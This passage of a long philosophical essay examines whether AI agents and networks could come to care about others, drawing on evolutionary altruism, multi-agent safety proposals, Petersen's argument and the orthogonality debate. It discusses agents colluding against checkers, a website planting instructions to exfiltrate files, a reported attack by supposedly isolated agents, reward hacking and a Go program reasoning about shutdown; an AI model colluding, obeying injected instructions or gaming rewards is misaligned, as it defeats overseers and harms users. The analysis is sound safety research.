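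Even so, the results weaken the contrast between a network with many goals and a single system with one. They also suggest that a network can be more coherent than its members. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from the same model, the variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers, and the bias stayed the same. If the model in the example above has a squared bias of 1 and a variance of 2, averaging ten answers cuts the variance to 0.2 and the incoherence to 17%. As with voting, the group would still make the mistakes that the copies share, and would make them more consistently.

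### Would a network be safer?

Some researchers think we should build advanced AI as a network, partly because a network would be less likely to pursue a dangerous goal as a whole. Drexler proposes that AI could develop as a wide range of services, each of which performs a limited task, such as translating a text or designing a part. Together, the services could do almost anything, because one of them would be developing new services. General ability would belong to the whole system, and no single service would need broad goals of its own. People could also have the services check and compete with one another.

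This only works if the services don't collude. Drexler argues that collusion is fragile and easy to disrupt, and the pricing example gives this some support. Sellers that never meet again have no reason not to undercut each other, so a developer could similarly discourage collusion by using new checkers for each job and erasing their memories afterwards. Using several different checkers also helps, because copies of one model might all go along with the same deception without communicating. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, supposedly isolated OpenAI agents coordinated in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to an investigation by the research organisation METR.

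*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, a 2026 position paper by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, argues that developers should restrict what each agent can know, do and spend, and combine many such agents to handle large tasks. For example, an office assistant that can read private files and untrusted websites should not also be able to send messages, because a website could contain instructions to send the files to a stranger.

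Splitting these abilities among three agents isn't enough if the agents can pass anything to each other. The agent that reads the website could forward the instructions to the agent with the files, which could forward the files to the agent that sends messages. Hyland and colleagues therefore want narrow channels between agents, with records of what passes through them. A channel that carries only "yes" or "no" is much harder to misuse than one that carries free text. They also say the orchestrator needs limits, because one with access to everything would be a single powerful system again.

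Proponents of loosely coupled networks concede that such a network would have less general ability than a single system using the same amount of computation, and that single systems are better for some purposes. Narrow channels between agents also make it harder to hand work from one to another. Developers under competitive pressure might therefore widen the channels, and the network would then lose much of its safety advantage.

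In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev and colleagues warn that human-level general intelligence might first appear in a group of agents with complementary skills, even if no single agent has it. Tests of individual agents could miss this completely. They propose that agents trade with each other in controlled markets, where people can limit contact with the outside economy, track each agent's reputation and audit what it does. A market can set prices that work like Pigou's tolls, but its participants may also learn to collude, as the pricing experiments show.

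*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of agents can fail. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals still fail to work together, as when rescuers search the same gully twice. In conflict, agents with different goals end up with a worse result than they could have had, as selfish drivers do. In collusion, agents cooperate in a way that harms others.

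Agents that cared about each other would have less reason for conflict, but they could still fail to coordinate, and they might collude more readily. A developer who wants a safe network therefore has to consider whom the agents care about as well as how much. If an agent's concern arose from working with other agents, it might extend only to those agents and not to the people their work affects.

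## Can helping others become an end in itself because it saves thinking?

Psychological egoists accept that people often want to help each other, but deny that anyone wants this for its own sake. Stich describes practical reasoning as a chain in which desires and beliefs produce further desires. Egoists think the desire to help always comes from an earlier, self-interested desire. For example, a man wants to feel good, believes he will feel good if he helps his neighbour move house, and so wants to help. Opponents of egoism reply that the chain sometimes starts with a desire for the neighbour's good.

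Since the man carries the same boxes either way, it is hard to tell who is right by watching him. The psychologist Daniel Batson has run dozens of experiments to rule out, one by one, the selfish explanations of helping. Stich is not entirely convinced that the experiments succeed. He also points out that Batson's participants were all American and nearly all college students, so even a complete success would not show that people everywhere have non-selfish motives.

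Schulz (2016), in *Altruism, egoism, or neither*, argues that deciding whether to help takes more thought for an egoist, which has to work out whether helping will serve its own ends, than for an organism that simply wants to help. The organism that wants to help decides faster and uses less attention and concentration, which are demanding for any animal. Schulz concludes that organisms often face evolutionary pressure to stop being purely egoistic.

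### When thinking costs more than it saves

Suppose that helping gains the helper 5 in 80% of its meetings with others and loses it 5 in the rest. A deliberating egoist always judges correctly whether helping will pay, but the thinking costs it 2 per meeting. It helps only when helping pays, so on average it gets

0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2.

A direct helper helps at every meeting without asking whether it pays. It makes a mistake in one meeting out of five, but on average it gets

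0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 5 = 3.

More generally, let p be the probability that helping pays, g the gain when it does, l the loss when it doesn't, and k the cost of thinking. The deliberator averages pg − k and the direct helper pg − (1 − p)l, so the direct helper does better when

(1 − p)l < k.

The left side is the average loss that thinking prevents. The gain g makes no difference, because both agents help whenever helping benefits them. If the loss is 5 and thinking lowers the payoff by 2, they do equally well when helping benefits them 60% of the time.

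There is also a third policy, which is never to help. The table compares the average results of all three.

| Helping pays | Deliberate | Always help | Never help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | −0.5 | −2 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 80% | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 95% | 2.75 | 4.5 | 0 |

Deliberation is the best policy only when helping benefits the helper between 40% and 60% of the time. Above that range, a direct desire to help is better because it saves the effort of thinking, but below it, indifference is better for the same reason. The argument is therefore a reason to expect concern for others only where helping usually benefits the helper.

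The size of the possible loss also matters. If a mistake reduces the helper's payoff by 500 instead of 5, and thinking still reduces it by 2, the direct helper does better only when helping is beneficial more than 99.6% of the time. Saved thinking can easily explain why someone holds a door open without calculating. It can explain large sacrifices only if they almost always benefit the person making them, at least in evolutionary fitness, as a parent's care for a child may do.

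### For whose sake?

Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, explain why an animal needs so much thinking to work out whether helping another will benefit it. The answer depends on how closely the two are related, how likely the other is to return the favour, whether the group punishes those who don't help, and more. Each of these is hard to estimate, and combining them is harder. With a stranger, an animal often lacks the information to reach a reliable conclusion. Evolution therefore has to favour shortcuts that work well enough most of the time.

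An ultimate desire to help is one such shortcut. *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism* (Piccinini and Schulz, 2018) distinguishes two kinds: classical altruism, a desire to help others at least partly for their sake, and nonclassical altruism, a desire to help them for the sake of the helper. Both kinds of altruist want the other's good and have no further aim, although the phrase "for the sake of the helper" can be misread as implying a hidden selfish motive. They differ in how they came to want the other's good.

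A classical altruist's desire to help others usually comes from an inborn disposition, such as the urge to soothe a crying baby, which evolved at least partly because it helped others to survive and reproduce. A nonclassical altruist's desire to help comes from a mechanism that evolved only because it benefited its owner. The main example of such a mechanism is learning from reward, which even sea slugs can do. Piccinini and Schulz think soldiers often become nonclassical altruists. Training and combat reward them for looking after their comrades and punish them for failing to, until they care about their comrades much as they do about their families.

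An animal doesn't need to learn to help certain others if helping them is beneficial in every generation, whatever the social circumstances. Needy offspring are the clearest case, and Piccinini and Schulz add needy mates and perhaps injured members of the group. Learning is better when the right choice of whom to help varies from one generation to the next but stays fairly stable within a lifetime. Wolves, vervet monkeys and vampire bats, for example, live in groups that members can join and leave, and some members take food without sharing any. An inborn urge to help everyone in the group would let these freeloaders exploit the rest, while working out every case from self-interest would take too much thought. An animal that finds it rewarding to help members who do their share avoids both problems.

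However, reward can strengthen a desire to help only after the animal has had that desire at least once. Piccinini and Schulz think the first desire usually comes from classical altruism, because an egoist often can't tell that helping would benefit it. A mind without any inborn concern for others might then have no desire to help that reward could strengthen. But the example of the soldiers suggests a way around this, since a recruit can start helping because a sergeant is watching.

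### How a means becomes an end

Philosophers and psychologists noticed long ago that people come to want for their own sake things they first wanted as means. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill explained this by association. People first want money for what it buys, but they connect it with pleasure so often that some would rather have it than spend it. Mill thought that people could come to want virtue in the same way, and that whatever they come to want like this becomes part of their happiness. A woman may want her friend's success for its own sake, for example, and it may be part of her happiness only for that reason. An egoist who says that she is therefore still pursuing her own happiness has accepted that she wants her friend's success for its own sake.

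In 1937, the psychologist Gordon Allport used the term "functional autonomy" for motives that outlive their original purpose. One of his examples is a mother who doesn't want her baby and looks after it partly because she fears what the neighbours will say. As she cares for the baby, she comes to love it, and her care no longer depends on that fear. Other motives fade once they lose their purpose. Most people who move to a desert, for example, soon lose the desire to carry an umbrella. The term describes the motives that survive but doesn't explain why only some do.

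Stich suggests an explanation that also involves saving mental work. In his example, a teenager wants to make the US Olympic track team, believes that he will if he goes for a long run every day, and so forms a desire to run every day. He later realises that he will never be fast enough, but he still wants to run, and not as a means to anything else. To prevent this, the mind would have to remember which beliefs led to each desire and delete the desire whenever one of those beliefs changed. Stich doubts that our minds keep such records, and if they don't, some desires will remain after the beliefs that led to them have changed.

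Another of his examples is closer to helping. As a child, Emma obeys her community's moral rules because she thinks God will punish her if she doesn't. As an adult she no longer expects punishment, but she still wants to obey some of the rules. If those rules require helping people, she has acquired an ultimate desire to help. Stich cites the philosopher Chandra Sripada's proposal that natural selection may have given people a mechanism for acquiring ultimate desires to follow their community's rules, whatever those are, because a community coordinates better when its members follow the same rules. This mechanism could work without the person ever fearing punishment. Altruism would then differ between communities with different rules, and some communities might have no altruists.

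These routes can all turn almost anything into an end, which weakens them as explanations of concern for others. Association produces misers as well as philanthropists, and a community can teach its children to want revenge. The ends a mind acquires this way depend on what it has practised, so a mind that has spent its life deceiving others for profit might come to enjoy deception.

### Is a cheap rule a motive?

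The direct helper in the example only has to help at every meeting, and a reflex could make it do so. Schulz acknowledges this, and argues that the pressure away from egoism can produce altruists, but also animals that don't have to care about anyone and help only by reflex or because they have learned to help those who help them.

Piccinini and Schulz count an organism as an altruist or an egoist only if it represents a goal. An immediate urge to help a particular individual is enough, even if it isn't a complete thought. A cow that lets down its milk when someone handles its udder has no such goal, so it is neither an altruist nor an egoist. They also argue that egoism is the wrong default explanation for helping, because reflexes and other automatic processes evolved before desires and are easier for evolution to produce. The cells of a body often benefit other cells to their own detriment,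 and few theorists think they have motives.

We can apply this test by blocking the usual form of help and seeing what happens. A bird that pushes food into any open beak near it will do nothing for a chick that can't open its beak. A father who wants his sick daughter to eat will try soup, then ice cream, and then call a doctor. He may think very hard about how to help her, even though he doesn't consider whether to do it.

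Saving thinking therefore favours a desire to help only when an animal should nearly always help but the best way to help varies. Piccinini and Schulz expect classical altruism towards kin for the same reason, because helping kin is nearly always beneficial but there are many ways to do it. If the best way to help is also constant, a reflex takes less thinking than a desire. If both whether and how to help vary, the animal has to deliberate about both.

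### The egoist with a fixed belief

Before Schulz argued that altruistic motives save thinking, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson had argued that such motives are more reliable than selfish ones. *Unto Others* (1998) compares altruistic parents, who want their children to do well, with parents who only want pleasure and freedom from pain. An altruistic parent has to notice that the child is in trouble. A pleasure-seeking parent also has to feel distressed by it and believe that helping will end the distress, and either of these extra steps can fail. If each step works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the altruistic parent helps in 95% of cases and the pleasure-seeking parent in 86%. Sober and Wilson concluded that natural selection is unlikely to have made parents purely egoistic.

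Stich, in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (2007), found none of their arguments convincing, although he thought the best of them raised deep questions about how the mind works. The difficulty is that evolution could have given egoistic parents a fixed belief, which evidence and argument could not change, that they will feel best if they help their children. These parents would then help just as reliably as altruists.

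Schulz defended Sober and Wilson against part of this criticism in *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* (2011). Two years later, in a conference paper also called *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither*, he accepted that an egoist with a suitably "sticky" belief could behave exactly like an altruist, but gave a new argument that such egoists wouldn't last. Beliefs and desires are useful because they let an animal simplify complicated decisions as its circumstances change, and a belief that never changes doesn't help it do that. The egoist starts from the desire for pleasure and always reaches the desire to help through the same belief. An animal that started from the desire to help would skip a step, and one that helped by reflex would skip even more. Schulz therefore expects the sticky belief to be a temporary stage on the way to one or the other.

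The pressure does seem to run in this direction, but it may be very weak. Deliberating about every encounter takes a lot of thought, whereas relying on one fixed belief might take almost none. Evolution often leaves small inefficiencies in place, especially if removing them means rebuilding something that works.

An egoist can also save most of the thinking without a belief that resists change. Suppose it works out once that helping usually benefits it, adopts a rule of always helping, and reviews the rule every hundred meetings. If each review reduces its total payoff by 2, that is 0.02 per meeting, so in the original example the egoist averages 2.98 instead of the direct helper's 3. If conditions then change so that helping benefits the helper only 30% of the time, the egoist will stop helping at its next review, while a direct helper whose desire doesn't change will keep losing 2 per meeting.

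Piccinini and Schulz describe egoism as too demanding because an egoist has to derive every act of helping from its own interests. But an egoist can follow a rule of helping instead of working out each case. It still needs enough information to judge whether the rule benefits it on average, and animals may lack even that. Reward can adjust an animal's desires without any such judgement, which may be why so many animals rely on it. For a mind that can reason about its own rules, though, saving thought is a good reason to stop deliberating about every favour but a much weaker reason to want the good of others for its own sake.

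### Adaptation or by-product?

If evolution favoured a desire to help because of what the helping achieved, the desire is an adaptation and not a by-product of thinking. Classical altruism is mostly of this kind. The time and effort that deliberation takes explain why the adaptation takes the form of a desire, but the animal would not have it unless helping had been a net benefit to its ancestors, counting the benefit to their relatives.

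Nonclassical altruism is closer to a by-product of learning from reward. Such learning evolved to serve the learner, in animals that sometimes lived alone. It produces concern for others only where others reward that concern, whether or not they intend to create an altruist.

Tom's desire to run is fully a by-product, because nothing selected or rewarded it for its own sake. Piccinini and Schulz don't rule out something similar with helping. An animal that has often helped another might come to want to help it, much as people learn to ride a bicycle by practising. They don't claim that this is common or even possible. The explanation that best fits the idea of unselfish motives arising by accident therefore has the least evidence.

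In all these cases, something has to change what the agent ultimately wants. Natural selection, reward and forgetting can each do this. The agent's own reasoning about how to save effort can't do it as easily, because an agent that wants only its own gain will treat even a very useful habit of helping as a means to that gain. It could make itself care about others if it had the power, but it would need a reason to give up the option to stop helping.

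### If thinking became cheap

The direct helper's advantage depends on how much effort thinking takes. If this falls from 2 to 0.5 in the example, helping has to be worthwhile more than 90% of the time for the direct helper to do better. If thinking takes no effort and is always correct, the direct helper never does better, and the pressure that Schulz describes disappears.

Even if thinking took no effort, however, it wouldn't always be correct, because it can't replace missing information. Suppose the deliberator misjudges a quarter of the meetings where helping would benefit it and a quarter of those where it wouldn't. It then averages 2.75, less than the direct helper's 3. The two tie when it misjudges a fifth of each. There is therefore still a case for helping without calculating, but a clever egoist would notice its own poor judgement and adopt the rule of always helping, again as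 a means to its own ends. Uncertainty about others can thus give an egoist a reason to behave generously without giving it any reason to abandon egoism.

Making thinking easier also wouldn't directly remove concern that already exists. A mother who could suddenly foresee which of her children would repay her care wouldn't stop loving the others. She wants all of them to do well, and judged by that aim, giving up the desire would be a mistake. Selection or learning might still weaken such desires over time.

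More thinking might even widen people's concern for others. Vlerick (2020), in *Explaining human altruism*, argues that evolution prepared people to help relatives, partners and members of their own groups, but that reasoning leads some of them to help strangers too. People who send money to a famine on another continent know that the recipients are strangers who will never repay them. Vlerick therefore thinks these donors give because they have reflected on what they ought to do, not simply because an instinct suited to small groups is misfiring. He borrows the philosopher Peter Singer's phrase for this, the "escalator of reason". Someone who thinks that a neighbour's hunger is a reason to help may find no relevant difference between the neighbour and a stranger, and so end up with obligations she didn't expect.

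Many people give because their society expects it, and Vlerick accepts that this explains a good deal. But he points out that nobody scolds people for not giving blood, and that campaigns for donors rely on arguments, such as that a donation can save lives. He also thinks that many norms of generosity began when someone argued for them. His evidence that reasoning itself makes people more generous is thin. He cites a study that found more altruistic behaviour among better-educated people, but the study suggests that education makes people better at absorbing social norms. The appeal to save lives may also persuade donors more through sympathy than through reasoning.

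Vlerick argues that reasoning has no content of its own, so it leads to altruism only if the person already has something for it to extend, such as empathy or a sense of fairness. Without these, he thinks, people would use their reasoning to serve themselves and their close relatives. On this view, if thinking took less effort, a mind that already cared about someone could come to care about more people, but a purely selfish mind would only get better at getting what it wants. The philosopher Steve Petersen is more hopeful about agents that have to work out what their own goals are.

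## Would an agent that had to learn its goals come to share the goals of others?

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a very intelligent machine might become ethical in the course of working out what its own goal is. His test case is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and nothing else, and would dismantle a city for the metal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), had used it as an example of a highly intelligent agent with a goal that no person would share. Petersen's argument has six steps:

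1. Nobody can write out a complex goal completely in advance, so the machine has to learn part of it.
2. To learn a final goal is to reason about it, and the only standard available is coherence, meaning how well the machine's beliefs and goals fit together.
3. A coherent agent has to agree with its future selves about what to pursue.
4. Software can split, merge and copy itself, so no sharp line separates a machine's future selves from its successors.
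5. No sharp line separates the machine from the people who made it either, or those people from everyone else.
6. A machine that looks for coherence among all these goals is reasoning much as an ethical person does.

Unlike Schulz's argument that a direct desire to help saves thinking, this one would still apply if thinking took no effort.

### Learning what a vague goal means

Programmers who give a machine the goal of making paperclips can't settle beforehand every question about what counts as a paperclip, such as whether to include a staple, a clip that snaps at the first touch, or one 20 nanometres long. Some of the answers matter a great deal. If a paperclip counts only when someone might use it to hold paper, the machine has a reason to leave some people and some paper in existence.

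An agent can easily learn instrumental goals, because it can drop any that don't serve its final goal. Learning a final goal faces what Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. Suppose a machine switches its final goal from making paperclips to making staples. If it does so because staples make office workers happier, then happy office workers were its final goal all along. If it has no such reason, the switch is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything.

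Petersen's solution is specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists of making a vague end more precise. In Dickens's *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge starts out wanting money and ends up wanting good cheer. We can say that he changed his final goal, or that he always wanted to be happy and found out what happiness involves. Petersen sees no sharp line between the two descriptions, because "happiness" was too vague to guide Scrooge until he had made it more specific. The standard for specifying a goal is coherence. For example, a goal needs revision if it both requires and forbids tiny paperclips, or if it requires making them from a material that doesn't exist.

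Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, describes a design for such a learner, which Bostrom adapted from the researcher Daniel Dewey. The machine considers many possible goals U<sub>1</sub>, U<sub>2</sub> and so on, and estimates how likely each is to be the right one. It then values an outcome w at

P(U<sub>1</sub>)U<sub>1</sub>(w) + P(U<sub>2</sub>)U<sub>2</sub>(w) + …

If the machine is 80% confident that only usable paperclips count and 20% confident that any paperclip counts, a plan for 100 usable clips scores 100, because they count under either goal. A plan for 300 microscopic clips scores 0.2 × 300 = 60, so the machine makes the usable ones. If its confidence in the first goal fell to 60%, the microscopic clips would score 120 and the machine would make those instead.

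Something has to determine these probabilities. In one of Bostrom's examples, a machine's goal is to bring about whatever he has described in a sealed envelope. As the machine learns more about Bostrom, it changes its beliefs about the goal while the goal itself stays the same. Petersen is willing to call this learning a final goal. This arrangement avoids Hume's dilemma, but it also limits what learning can achieve. If the envelope describes only paperclips, a perfect learner will end up wanting only paperclips.

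A learner may also drift towards goals that are easy to satisfy, like the fox who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. Petersen calls this "thinkful wishing", the reverse of wishful thinking.

### Consistency over time

The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom replied that the man could still be excellent at prediction and planning, which is all Bostrom means by intelligence.

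Sharon Street imagines the life of Hortense, who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays. Hortense books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic. She knows she will be horrified when the day comes and cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. Her Tuesday self will remember the whole plot. She seems more like two people in conflict than one person with an odd preference. Bostrom himself holds that an agent normally has a reason to preserve its final goals, because its future self is more likely to achieve them if it still has them. Petersen concludes that a coherent agent must agree with its future selves.

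That seems right, but it doesn't settle what they should agree on. Street, who was defending indifference to future Tuesdays, also described a man who could have it without conflict. He feels pain on Tuesdays but doesn't mind it, so no later self objects to the operation. As Chappell (2009) pointed out in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, the man could even tell that it was Tuesday from his calm reaction to pain. Petersen accepts that this man is coherent, and says he really avoids distress, on every day of the week.

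Some philosophers in the tradition of Immanuel Kant, such as Christine Korsgaard, think that acting consistently is enough to make an agent ethical. Gibbard (1999), in *Morality as consistency in living*, objected that there could be a perfectly coherent Caligula, a tyrant who wants as much suffering as possible. His plans for tomorrow would fit his plans for next year, and his future selves would cooperate without being forced. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick had met a similar problem when he found egoism and utilitarianism each coherent, although they contradict each other (*Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing*, 2014). Coherence alone would then leave an agent free to choose either. Petersen's argument also relies on facts about software, which he thinks would lead a coherent agent to share the goals of others.

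### From future selves to other people

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism*, and Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons*, tried to extend concern for one's own future into concern for others. A man who goes to the dentist today to avoid toothache next year doesn't feel that pain now, but it still gives him a reason to go. If future pain can give him a reason to act, perhaps another person's pain can too. The usual objection is that the man will benefit from going to the dentist, whereas someone who makes a sacrifice for a stranger gets nothing in return.

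This objection assumes that the man in the dentist's chair is, in a clear sense, the same man who later avoids the toothache. Sidgwick thought common sense supported it. He considered the distinction between individuals real and fundamental, and he couldn't see how anyone could prove that it didn't matter to a person's ultimate aims. Parfit argued that the distinction is less deep. This is hard to accept about human beings, each of whom has one body and one continuous life, but easier to accept about software.

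Bostrom suggests that advanced software agents might copy themselves, swap memories and download each other's skills until they resembled a "functional soup" more than a society of separate persons. The soup would be a network without a centre, and its processes would be loosely coupled if each could run for a while between exchanges. He proposes that we might count its members by "teleological threads", lines of processes with the same final values, instead of by bodies or memories.

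Petersen builds on this by arguing that if a thousand altered copies will carry on a machine's work, there may be no answer to which one is really that machine, so it has to plan with all of them. It can also look back to the people who designed it. They presumably wanted paperclips for holding paper, which would steer the machine towards making useful ones. If the designer was a mad scientist who wanted revenge on the owner of an office supply store, the machine would notice that she had predecessors too. Petersen thinks that by repeating this reasoning, the machine would eventually take account of everyone's goals.

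### Concern for strangers, or a wider self?

Even without a sharp line, a machine could care more about some agents than others. It might care about each successor in proportion to how far their goals overlap. If each generation keeps 90% of the previous one's goals, the weight falls gradually, to about 35% (0.9<sup>10</sup>) for the tenth generation and about 0.5% for the fiftieth. An unrelated agent might get even less.

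Shared final values also hold a teleological thread together. The paperclip maximiser wants its copies to succeed because they make paperclips, so they form a team and can remain one even if distance delays their messages. If one copy started to prefer gardens to paperclips, the others would have a reason to stop it. In a loosely coupled network of such agents, each could regard a great many others as part of itself and still have no concern for outsiders.

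Nagel and Parfit were also arguing against the egoist, who wants good things for himself. If there is no deep fact about who he is, he has less reason to favour himself. The paperclip maximiser isn't an egoist. It doesn't care who makes the paperclips, and would give up its own existence for more of them. If someone convinced it that nothing deep separates it from humanity, it would still want paperclips. The argument has more force against software agents that want rewards for themselves, because two such agents that expected to merge would find it hard to say which future rewards belonged to which agent.

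An agent also has less reason to accommodate its past selves than its future ones. Hortense has to reckon with her Tuesday self because that self can cancel the operation, but her past selves can't cancel anything. A woman who wanted to be a ballerina at six isn't incoherent if she becomes a dentist. People know roughly why evolution made sex enjoyable, but they use contraception without thinking they have misunderstood their own goals. The designers' intentions do matter if the machine's goal is to do what they meant, but then concern for those intentions was in the envelope from the start.

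Even a machine that considered everyone's goals would have to decide how much weight to give each one. Petersen discusses a similar problem faced by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who had to choose between posts at Harvard and Columbia. In Petersen's invented scores, Harvard is better for research and comfort, and Columbia is better for culture. The last two columns give the totals under two sets of weights for these three criteria.

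| | Research | Comfort | Culture | Weights 5, 3, 2 | Weights 3, 3, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 | 67 | 61 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 | 61 | 69 |

The sets of weights are all consistent, but they lead to different choices. Petersen thinks one combination could still be better for Raiffa, because all three values contribute to something like his happiness. It is less clear that the goals of a machine and a stranger contribute to any one thing. A machine that gave the stranger's goals no weight would be as consistent as one that gave them equal weight. Most ethical theories require some impartiality, but an agent can be coherent without it.

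### Would greater intelligence be enough?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost every combination of intelligence and final goal is possible, so a brilliant agent could want something trivial. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that people read this either as a claim that very few combinations are impossible or as a claim that a highly intelligent agent is about equally likely to have any goal. If nearly all highly intelligent machines turned out to be kind, only the second claim would be false.

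Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the orthogonality thesis is plausible only for a narrow kind of intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. A machine that could escape human control would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task. They imagine a Go program that realises it can't win if someone turns it off. The program is already reasoning about more than the game, so they ask why it could never realise that some things matter more than winning.

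Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the program could consider this thought and reject it. An agent needs a criterion to compare two goals. A paperclip maximiser that considers preserving ecosystems instead will ask which choice leads to more paperclips, which usually means keeping its present goal. Intelligence helps an agent reject false claims as well as accept true ones, so a program for which "matters more" means "wins more games of Go" would correctly reject the claim that something matters more than winning.

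Häggström acknowledges that this reasoning would fail if objective moral truths existed, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover them, and every such agent that knew them acted on them. He doubts that all three conditions hold. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, concentrates on the third condition. A machine might answer moral questions perfectly and write excellent papers on ethics without caring about morality. Some philosophers, called internalists, hold that nobody can sincerely judge an act to be right without some motivation to do it. Dung answers that this is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement, so it doesn't rule out a machine that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone. Internalists would conclude only that the machine hadn't sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

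These replies work well for an agent that knows what it wants. Dung compares it to a footballer who wants his team to win, and so has a reason not to start supporting the other side. But Petersen's machine is still learning what its goal is, so it can't use a settled goal as its criterion. Häggström similarly thinks people try out different aims partly because they can't see their final goals clearly. Petersen's argument is therefore strongest while an agent's goal is vague, though how far the goal can shift depends on what is vague about it. An agent unsure what counts as a paperclip might come to include staples, but it wouldn't obviously come to include human welfare.

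Häggström also describes an intermediate possibility, which the researcher Stuart Armstrong suggested to him. As agents reflect, their goals might change and then settle at one of several end points, depending on which goals the agents started with.

### Simple goals and the odds

Petersen himself identifies another gap, which is that a programmer might specify the alloy, shape and range of sizes of a paperclip so exactly that the machine has nothing left to learn about its goal. He is inclined to think that so simple a goal couldn't support a real mind, but offers this only as a possibility. He says that if he is wrong, we would still be in serious trouble.

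Dung gives some evidence that a program with a simple goal can be highly skilled. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to maximise a numerical reward that its developers define. Developers can train programs to excel at collecting almost any such reward, including the score in a video game. Some programs have learned to collect points by moving in circles instead of playing properly. Dung leaves open whether a simple reward could also produce a general ability to do complex real-world tasks, and whether the same reasoning applies to systems that learn in other ways.

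Petersen put the chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical at about 30%. He notes that the argument needs several claims to be true together, which is less likely than any one of them. If there were six independent claims, each would need a probability of about 82% for all six to have a 30% chance of being true (0.82<sup>6</sup> ≈ 0.30). Lowering the probability of the step from copies to strangers to 20%, and leaving the others at 82%, would reduce the total to about 7%. In his 2020 paper, Petersen called the comfort his argument had offered "pretty cold".

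### Building the concern in

That paper turns from what a machine would do by itself to how people might design one. Petersen still treats coherence as the final standard for choosing between beliefs and goals, but says that an agent can't pursue coherence for its own sake. It must first want some things, just as a host must know which guests get along before she can plan the seating.

Petersen therefore suggests giving the machine many simple rewards and letting it work out what they have in common. Rewarding only smiles would be dangerous, because the machine could fill the world with tiny smiling faces. But it might also get rewards for laughter, contented sighs, people's reports that they are happy and the absence of coercion. These signals sometimes conflict, and in trying to balance them the machine might discover that most of them come from human happiness, and pursue that. Petersen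 calls such agents "miktotelic", from Greek words for "blended" and "goal".

The main difficulty is finding the right mixture of ingredients, because designers might not get the chance to correct a first mistake with a superintelligent machine. The proposal also differs on where concern for others comes from. Designers have to put in the ingredients of that concern, and coherence can then extend and refine it. This is close to Vlerick's view of how reasoning extends human altruism.

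### Adopting another agent's goal on purpose

An agent with a definite goal can still have a reason to change it. Häggström imagines that a much more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its code. The captor promises to build and maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the prisoner adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds if the prisoner refuses. The prisoner works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips, so it rewrites its goal and from then on wants to preserve ecosystems for their own sake.

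Bostrom describes a less violent version that is directly relevant to networks of separate agents. An agent may miss good deals because others don't trust it to keep its side. If it makes keeping its commitments a final goal, and lets others check that it has done so, they can trust it. In the earlier pricing example, two sellers who meet only once would each earn 5 instead of 2 if both did this and agreed to charge the high price. This gives a selfish agent a reason to give up the option of stopping, which the argument about saved thinking did not.

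Bostrom mentions a further reason involving evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the world. An agent that follows this theory might come to care about others like itself, because its choice to do so would be evidence that they had done the same. Copies of one model might reason this way about each other. But he adds that the agent could get the same result by acting each time as if it cared about them, much as an egoist can follow a rule of helping others.

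Storage limits can make an agent less likely to share the goals of others. Bostrom notes that an agent has a reason to delete any part of its goal that takes up a lot of memory and hardly ever affects a decision. It might first delete its concern for strangers it rarely meets.

All these changes require agents that can alter their own goals, and the trading case also requires that others can inspect those goals. A developer could give software agents both features more easily than evolution could give them to animals. But such agents would come to value something narrower than the good of others. For example, the two sellers would keep their promises to each other but would have made none to their customers.

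## Have AI systems come to favour others without being trained to?

AI systems often act helpfully, but developers train most chat models to do so. Better evidence of a non-selfish motive that nobody built in would be an agent giving something up for another without being instructed or rewarded to do so, even when the other can't return the favour. This would rule out obedience, trade, and help that involves no sacrifice.

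### Ends and means

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose a test of what an agent is trying to achieve. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it, provided that action were guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow, so she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway.

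Let π be what the agent does, π′ an alternative, U the agent's payoff and Y the outcome. The main condition is

E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π].

Suppose an agent uses 2 units of computation to help a partner finish a task, and the partner's success is worth 5 units to the agent. The agent gets 3 if it helps and 0 if it doesn't. If the partner were certain to succeed anyway, the agent would get 5 by not helping, so it would have no reason to help. The agent therefore helps in order to make the partner succeed, which means it intends the partner's success.

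The agent may still want that success only as a means. A robot fetching coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if it already had them. Similarly, the 5 might be a payment the partner makes after succeeding. To find out whether the agent wants the success only as a means, we also have to hold the payment fixed.

| Why the agent helps | Partner certain to succeed anyway | Payment certain whatever happens |
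|---|---|---|
| It wants the partner to succeed | Stops | Helps |
| It wants the payment that follows success | Stops | Stops |
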